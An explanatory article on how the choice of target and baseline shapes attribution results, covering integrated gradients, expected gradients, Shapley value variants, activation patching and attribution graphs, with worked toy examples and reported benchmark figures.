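# How the choice of target and baseline changes what attribution methods reveal

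## What an attribution computes

An attribution method takes a number that a machine-learning model computes and divides it among the inputs or internal parts that produced it. For an image classifier, the method scores each pixel for its contribution to a label such as "goldfinch". For a language model, it can score each word of a prompt, or each of the model's internal units, for its contribution to the next word. Developers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The user first chooses a target, which is the number to explain, and a baseline, which is the state the method compares with the actual input. A different target or baseline can produce different, sometimes opposite, scores for the same model and input.

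### From tokens to a single number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total at each position, the residual stream. Activations are the intermediate numbers that arise along the way. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

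$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the output probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged.

A run of the model produces thousands of logits, but an attribution explains one number at a time, called the target. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a model $\mathcal{M}$ that maps a prompt to a logit for each token, and a metric $\mathcal{L}$ that maps those logits to a single number. The target can be one token's logit, the difference between two logits, a probability or a loss. It can also be a value inside the model, such as the activation of one neuron. The user must also choose which parts of the model receive scores, from whole layers down to single neurons at single positions.

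*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. A network has no natural way to leave an input out, because every slot must hold some number, so the baseline supplies that number. The paper suggests a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text.

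*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that each of 26 existing methods follows from three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the feature's influence. The way a feature is removed is the baseline, and the behaviour explained is the target. The paper noted that many earlier papers had discussed removal, but only a few had explicitly considered which behaviour to explain. This imbalance persists in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which lists five choices behind an attribution, including the reference point and the path from it to the input, but uses notation that fixes the target as the score of one class. Its main conclusion, that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", also applies to the choice of target.

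### An example with three tokens

Suppose a toy language model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1. Its logits are

$$A = 3x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad B = 3x_1, \qquad C = 0.$$

On this input the logits are 5, 3 and 0, and softmax gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The input $x_1$ supports A and B equally, while $x_2$ supports only A. Real models show the same pattern. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a good model continues with "Mary". Some parts of the model raise the logits of both names, because a name should follow, and other parts raise Mary's logit relative to John's.

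The toy logits are plain sums, so each input's share is its coefficient times the distance between its actual value and its baseline value:

| Baseline $(x_1, x_2)$ | Target | Change to explain | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | logit A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | A − B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | logit A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the zero baseline, $x_1$ raises both logits by 3, so it is the main reason that logit A is high but contributes nothing to A's lead over B. With the baseline (0, 1), $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets no credit for logit A. A's lead over B is 2 in both states, so there is no difference to attribute to either feature.

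All four rows are correct answers to different questions. The log-probability of A would give yet another division, because it depends on all three logits. The disagreement does not come from the attribution method. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and several related methods give identical scores on a linear model, though they can differ on a nonlinear one.

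### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest score is the gradient of the target $F$ with respect to an input, $\partial F / \partial x_i$. It measures sensitivity, the rate at which the target changes when $x_i$ changes slightly, and it needs no baseline. It does not measure contribution, which is how much an input added to the target relative to a baseline. For logit A in the toy model, the gradient is (3, 2) everywhere, even at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where neither input adds anything.

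Ancona and colleagues illustrate the gap with a linear forecast of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into $x_2$. If the investor put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, however, $x_1$ supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and $x_2$ only 10,000, so $x_1$ ranks first by contribution even though $x_2$ has the larger gradient.

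Multiplying the gradient by the input turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

This formula has an implicit baseline of zero, because the factor $x_i$ is $x_i - 0$. In text models each token enters as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish two ways of reducing it to one score. The length of the gradient vector measures sensitivity to that token. The dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding measures the token's contribution, which they call saliency. Both appear as heatmaps over words, and a reader cannot tell from the colours alone which quantity they show.

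### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, where a network's output is often flat, or saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays level. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, although only $x$ could have moved the function from 0 to 1. Trained networks also saturate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, while a photograph fades in from the baseline. The score for the correct class rises sharply early on, then flattens, and is barely changing by the time the photograph is complete.

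Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, collects gradients along the whole straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance from baseline to input. In the one-variable case, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives the full credit of 1.

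That the credit comes out whole is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so that a score of −2 represents a loss of two units of the target. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimate at between 20 and 300. If the scores add up to something far from the required total, the sum needs more steps.

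Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot show that a particular baseline is sensible. In the one-variable case, if the path starts at $x' = 1$, the function is already at its maximum. The change to explain is 0 and $x$ receives 0, which satisfies completeness.

### Shapley values

Dividing credit gets harder when inputs work only in combination. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it splits a joint cost among the players who ran it up. Let $N$ be the set of inputs and $v(S)$ the value of the target when only the inputs in a subset $S$ are present. The score of input $i$ is

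$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) also describes the Shapley value as a procedure. Inputs are added one at a time in a random order, and the Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the target when $i$ is added, taken over all orders. The formula does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. In the version closest to integrated gradients, absent inputs take their baseline values, $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$, and the scores again add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

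Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when the target and baseline are fixed. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller number along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from their baseline values to their actual ones. In either order, the function rises only at the second switch, so each input gets ½. A cruder test resets one input at a time to its baseline and records the drop. It gives each input 1, so the scores total twice the change in the function. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the first two answers "somewhat subjective", but they object more firmly to the computation the Shapley value requires.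 An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be switched in 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Patching activations

The same reasoning extends to the inside of a model, where the parts to score are activations. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures what happens to the target. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part of the model carries information about the landmark. Kramár and colleagues write the effect of patching a component $n$ as

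$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where "do" stands for the overwriting, $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt under study and $x^{\text{noise}}$ the reference prompt. The reference prompt is the baseline, and it fixes the question. Both sentences above are English statements about where a landmark stands, so a component that registers only those facts has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead pick out the parts that track language. (Researchers usually speak of ablation when the new value is a zero or an average.)

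Each patch needs its own run of the model, and the number of candidates is enormous. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

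The gradient comes from the clean run, and the whole computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. The formula is a close relative of gradient times input, with another prompt's activation in the place of zero. (The sign flips, because the score records what the replacement does to the target.)

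Attribution patching has the same weakness. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradient there is close to zero, and Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching then overlooks components that matter. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Nanda reports that the estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the residual stream, where a patch changes too much at once for a linear approximation. Both treat the method as a way to shortlist components that real patching should then confirm.

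### Latents and attribution graphs

Single neurons are awkward units to score because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. This is probably because a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, from a very large set. Many latents correspond to something a person can name. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a set of activations, whereas a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's outputs from its inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who call latents "features", trained transcoders with up to 30 million latents for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Roughly a hundred are active at any one token.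 The rewriting is imperfect, and a smaller 18-layer model with latents in place of its MLPs kept the same top next token on only half of the test prompts.

An attribution graph maps how latents act on one another, and on the output, for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the output logits, and error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt. The strength of the edge from a source $s$ to a later node $t$ is

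$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the gradient of $t$'s input with respect to it. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed while they compute this gradient, which makes the steps between latents linear, so the edges into a latent add up exactly to its input. An edge is thus gradient times input once more, and its unstated baseline is a latent switched off. The target enters when the researcher prunes the graph, since pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the chosen logits. With the default settings it removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

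The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths to the final token from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that promote each word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by steering attention, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as a partial view of the steps behind an output.

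Attribution graphs can recover a model's intermediate steps. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", using Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, and had another language model sort the latents into labelled groups. In 97 of the 100 graphs, they found a group for the unstated middle step (Texas in the Dallas example). Setting that group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely, including on prompts that Gemma had at first got wrong.

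## Reference inputs for images and tables

For an image or a row of a table, most users pick one fixed input as the baseline, usually all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a good baseline. First, the target should be near zero there. Completeness then makes the attributions add up to roughly $F(x)$, so a reader can treat them as shares of the prediction without reference to the baseline. Second, the baseline should carry no signal. A near-zero target does not guarantee this, because a small, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture could include traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, although black may give cleaner edges in the heatmap.

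*WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on molecules, still follows this advice. It uses a baseline of all zeros because all 14 of its networks predict that no pattern is present when given that input.

However, a zero input is not always neutral, and a function can have several neutral inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, illustrate both problems with toy functions. The function $x + 1$ equals 1 at the "natural" baseline of 0, while $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$ equals 0 at three different points. With a single variable, the choice among those three doesn't affect how credit is divided, because completeness assigns that variable the whole change in output. With two variables, the choice can change each one's share. Sarpong and Commey use the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). The function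 is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), so both are neutral baselines. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each variable with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ with the baseline (1, 0).

### Features that match the baseline

In the second case, $x_1$ gets a score of 0 because the integral is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$. Any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore gets a score of 0, however strongly the target depends on it.

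DeepLIFT, a faster method from Shrikumar and colleagues, has the same property. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two runs. For each step of the computation, it divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier, then combines the multipliers backwards through the network in the same way as gradients. An input's score is its overall multiplier times its difference from the baseline. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises by 1 while $x$ rises by 2. The multiplier is ½ and the score is 1, as with integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. However, the chain rule holds for gradients but not generally for these larger changes, and Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that compute the same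 function but get different DeepLIFT scores.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, uses a thought experiment to show how attributions can mislead when an input equals its baseline. A medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts high risk for a patient with a reading of 0, which would be fatal. Against an all-zero baseline, that reading gets an attribution score of exactly 0. Similarly, with a black baseline for images, the heatmap for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. Sturmfels and colleagues add that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to give missing features no credit. The problem arises because the value used for "missing" can also occur as a real measurement.

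Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied recordings of pressure along the gullet, in which low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Because the disease looks like zeros, a zero baseline removes credit from the region that shows it.

### Five baselines for a photograph

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on the Inception V4 classifier. Each baseline reflects a different idea of what it means for a pixel to be missing.

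A black baseline uses dark pixels to represent missing information, so dark objects receive little attribution. The maximum-distance baseline ensures that no pixel matches the baseline by moving each pixel value to whichever end of the allowed range is further away. Dark pixels become white and bright ones black, so each value moves by at least half the range. However, the result resembles a photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the original. The attribution therefore compares the photograph with another picture of the same scene rather than with an absence of information.

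A blurred copy of the photograph, used as the baseline, represents missing information as missing detail, which fits human intuition well. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a patch of even colour, that average is close to the original pixel value, so the patch gets little credit, while edges and fine texture get more.

Random noise avoids this preference for detail. The uniform baseline sets each pixel to a random value from the allowed range. Some of these values happen to be close to the real ones, and those pixels get scores near zero, so the heatmap has gaps that move with every new draw. The Gaussian baseline instead adds noise to the photograph, at a strength the user sets. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, $F(x')$ is close to $F(x)$ and there is almost no difference to divide among the pixels. As the noise grows, the baseline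 approaches the uniform one.

### Expected gradients

Random baselines suggest an obvious remedy, which is to draw many and average the scores. If the baselines follow a distribution $D$ with density $p_D$, the averaged score is

$$\phi_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\, p_D(x')\, dx'$$

The integral over $\alpha$ inside integrated gradients is an average too, so a single expectation can replace both:

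$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Erion and colleagues introduced this method, called expected gradients. To estimate it, one draws a baseline and a value of $\alpha$, computes one gradient, and averages the results over $k$ repetitions. Erion and colleagues draw the baselines from the training data, so a missing pixel can take any value that real images have at that position. Completeness still holds after averaging, but the scores now add up to $F(x)$ minus the average of $F$ over $D$. They therefore explain why this input scores higher or lower than a typical one.

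Expected gradients needs more computation than integrated gradients because each draw lands on a new path, whereas every gradient in integrated gradients refines the estimate along a single path. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws for their figures and found that, with equal numbers of samples, the attributions from expected gradients came less close to their required total than those from integrated gradients. They call it subjective whether avoiding blindness to one colour is worth the extra computation.

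A single baseline gives no credit to a feature that matches it, and averaging over training images does not always fix this. A pixel that matches one training image will differ from most of the others, so it usually keeps some credit. But in a linear model with weights $w_i$, the expected gradient is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$, the same score that a single baseline at the mean would give, so a feature with an average value gets no credit.

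The choice of $D$ also affects how the heatmap looks. If $D$ is Gaussian noise around the photograph, expected gradients is close to SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input to get cleaner maps. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that the maps are smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels in a real photograph. The network can then no longer rely on one pixel from a group of similar ones, so the map highlights the object more evenly.

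### Tabular data

In a table, zero often has a meaning of its own, as when a column codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six baselines on five data sets. Five of the baselines were the kinds described above, with a constant in place of the black image, and the sixth was an "expectation" baseline computed from a sample of training rows. The data ranged from 1,993 US communities with 100 features each to 50,000 card transactions with 30, and the widest table had 561 columns of motion-sensor data. They ran each baseline with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two estimators of Shapley values.

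To compare the results, Haug and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell. A steep fall means the attribution had found features the model needed. They used a neural network with only one hidden layer because a deeper one might have been less affected by the noise. For blurring, they shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the blurred values, because neighbouring columns in a table are usually unrelated.

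No baseline was best on every dataset. The constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines generally did well, while the uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random control. On the fraud data, all six performed equally well. Haug and colleagues suspect that baselines work better the more closely they follow the real distribution of the data. Drawing uniformly from each column can produce rows unlike any real one, and the most distant row may be an outlier. Sturmfels and colleagues had found uniform noise to be among the best baselines in a similar deletion test on photographs, so a ranking found on images does not carry over to tables.

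The constant baseline may have performed well partly because Haug and colleagues had rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, which makes an all-zero row the average row. Zero could be a much worse choice on raw data.

### Learned and neutral baselines

Work from 2026 still finds large effects of the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. All three integrate gradients from baseline to input, but Guided IG and Spectral IG do not follow the straight path. The scores below are on DiffID, a measure built from insertion and deletion tests, where higher is better:

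| Method | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, a blurred baseline gets nearly twice the score of a zero baseline. But each method has a different best baseline, so a recommendation for one may not apply to another.

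Geiger and colleagues build a new baseline for every input. They require it to score near zero for the disease, to look like a plausible scan, and to stay close to the patient's own. In other words, it is a healthy version of the same scan, which they generate with either a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a diffusion model. The zero factor now becomes useful. Wherever the healthy version equals the original, the score is 0, so a perfect healthy version would leave credit only on the diseased area. They tested this on three sets of medical images by measuring the share of attribution that fell outside the area marked as diseased, where lower is better:

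| Baseline | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 50 training images, averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images, averaged | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Using healthy scans from other people as the baseline helped little, and on the brain images it did worse than using all zeros. The improvement came from matching the baseline to the individual patient, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked area in every case.

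These figures measure agreement with annotations of the disease, which may differ from what the classifier uses. Geiger and colleagues accept that their classifiers may use information outside the marked areas. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the answer. A simple edge detector produced the more convincing heatmap because it outlined the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it. If a generated baseline had left that corner unchanged, integrated gradients would have assigned it zero attribution.

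Others define neutrality by the model's output. Izzo and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the baseline should lie on the model's decision boundary, where it favours neither class. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead specifies a neutral prediction that gives every class the same probability, 0.1% each for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its algorithm starts from the photograph, alters it step by step to move the prediction towards this even spread, and adds up the gradients of the target logit along the way. This search produces the reference image, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

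Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers. On five of them, FRInGe had the best average on an insertion test that checks whether the sizes of the scores match changes in the model's confidence. A method based on blurring did better on plain insertion and deletion, perhaps because those tests also blur the image. FRInGe's search can stop before the prediction is evenly spread across classes, and the scores then explain the difference from whatever image it reached. Imperceptible changes to an image can also alter a prediction, as in the altered-microscope problem, so the algorithm penalises speckled changes. The even prediction is also a choice, and Martino and Tschiatschek note that a user could instead aim for a tie between two classes or for one particular alternative.

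### Whether baseline dependence is a fault

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should stop treating baseline dependence as a failure of the methods. In their view, researchers go wrong only when they leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the canonical attribution. Otherwise, they write, "baseline dependence is the correct behaviour". Their product example supports this, since the scores (½, ½) explain the rise from a state with both inputs at 0, while (0, 1) explain what $x_2$ added once $x_1$ was already at 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise counts it as an advantage that an explicit baseline specifies the question.

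As part of their evidence, Sarpong and Commey wrongly credit Sturmfels and colleagues with showing that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can disagree on the sign of most features' scores. The cited article's heatmaps plot absolute values, which have no sign, and it uses the mean only to overwrite pixels in deletion tests. Sign reversals are possible, however. In a linear model with a positive weight $w$, a pixel of brightness 0.3 scores $+0.3w$ against black and $-0.2w$ against a mean of 0.5, and the same reversal affects every other pixel that is darker than the mean but not black. The article does not measure how often this happens in trained classifiers.

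Their main argument is arithmetically correct, but a stated baseline can still give a useless comparison. The score of 0 for the patient with no blood sugar correctly measures what the reading adds compared with a reading of 0, but a doctor would want the comparison with a healthy reading. The model's output can also mean little at the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that a physical system may never reach its mean state, which is common when there are many variables. Some of the disagreement between baselines may then come from how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and stating the baseline does not fix that.

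A verbal description such as "no signal" is not enough to specify a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to both black images and random noise, but Martino and Tschiatschek point out that the two can lead to qualitatively different explanations. Following Sarpong and Commey's advice therefore requires researchers to report the baseline's actual values or sampling rule, and they should also explain why that comparison is the relevant one.

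## Background data and Shapley values

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added, so computing it requires an output for every subset $S$ of known features. The value function $v(S)$ gives this output by replacing the unknown features, often with values from a sample of real rows called the background data.

Users of Shapley values often cite a proof that no other formula satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this proof takes the value function $v$ as given, so methods that choose $v$ differently can each compute "the" Shapley value of the same prediction and still disagree.

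### Single-baseline, interventional and conditional versions

Baseline Shapley, the version closest to integrated gradients, takes the missing values from one reference input $x'$, and an all-zero baseline causes the same problem for both methods. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with a column for gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if the column codes male as 0, but −10 if an equivalent model codes male as 1.

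Random-baseline Shapley draws the reference input from a distribution $D$, usually the background data, and averages:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\right]$$

Most papers call this the interventional or marginal version. The expected gradients method similarly averages integrated gradients over random baselines, and resampling activations from other prompts applies the same idea inside a network.

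The conditional version uses only the rows that match the input on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\right]$$

If $S$ contains only age and the applicant is 60, the interventional version fills in the other columns from people of all ages, while the conditional version uses only other 60-year-olds. The two versions are the same when the features are independent, because age then carries no information about the other columns.

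In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used the conditional version to define SHAP, the best-known Shapley method for machine learning. They suggested the interventional version as an approximation because conditional averages are hard to compute, and the name SHAP now covers both. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the variant for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default.

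### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data the two features are always equal. Both are 1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, so their mean is 0. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

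The columns differ only in the row for $x_2$ alone. In that row, the interventional version averages $x_1$ over all the data and gets 0. The conditional version uses only the data points with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is also 1.

Two features have two possible orders. In the interventional column, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5.

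### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes interventional scores as true to the model because they follow the function the model computes, and conditional scores as true to the data because they also reflect how the features vary together.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the best argument for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They separate a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. In the world, age may affect income, or both may depend on something else, but only the numbers entered cause the model's output. To find the effect of one number, a researcher should therefore fix it and draw the rest from their usual distribution. The conditional version instead shifts the rest to match the fixed number and credits that number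 with the effect of the shift. In the example, $x_2$ gets its 0.5 only because the value of $x_1$ can be inferred from it.

Under the interventional version, a feature that the model ignores always scores 0. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, illustrate this with a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company if and only if they are male. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, as if the model used both, while the interventional version gives 0.10 and 0. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to real records of diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional version still gave them non-zero scores.

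The argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version can run the model on rows that never occur. In the example, when only $x_2$ is known, half of the draws produce the row $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1$. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that training does not control what a model does on such rows. Two models can therefore behave identically on all real data and still get different explanations. The formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ give the same output on every row that can occur in the example. Their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, −100), while the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) for all three.

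A developer could exploit this. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

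The two sides disagree about whether models that agree on all real data count as the same model. If a model only ever receives rows like those in its training data, the difference between $x_1$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ never affects the output. It does when one feature changes without the other, for instance when a sensor fails or an applicant edits one line of a form. An auditor looking for discrimination can't rely on either version alone, because the conditional scores understate the role of sex in the hiring model and the interventional scores miss it in the fine-tuned census network.

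### What the experiments show

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they tested one case for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest score. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional score, like the expected gradient, is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output drops when the feature is set to its mean. Janzing and colleagues used this same formula as the correct answer in their numerical tests, so those tests have the same weakness.

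The second case used gene activity data from patients with a blood cancer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it also assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But the interventional ranking did about as well when they used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, but preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

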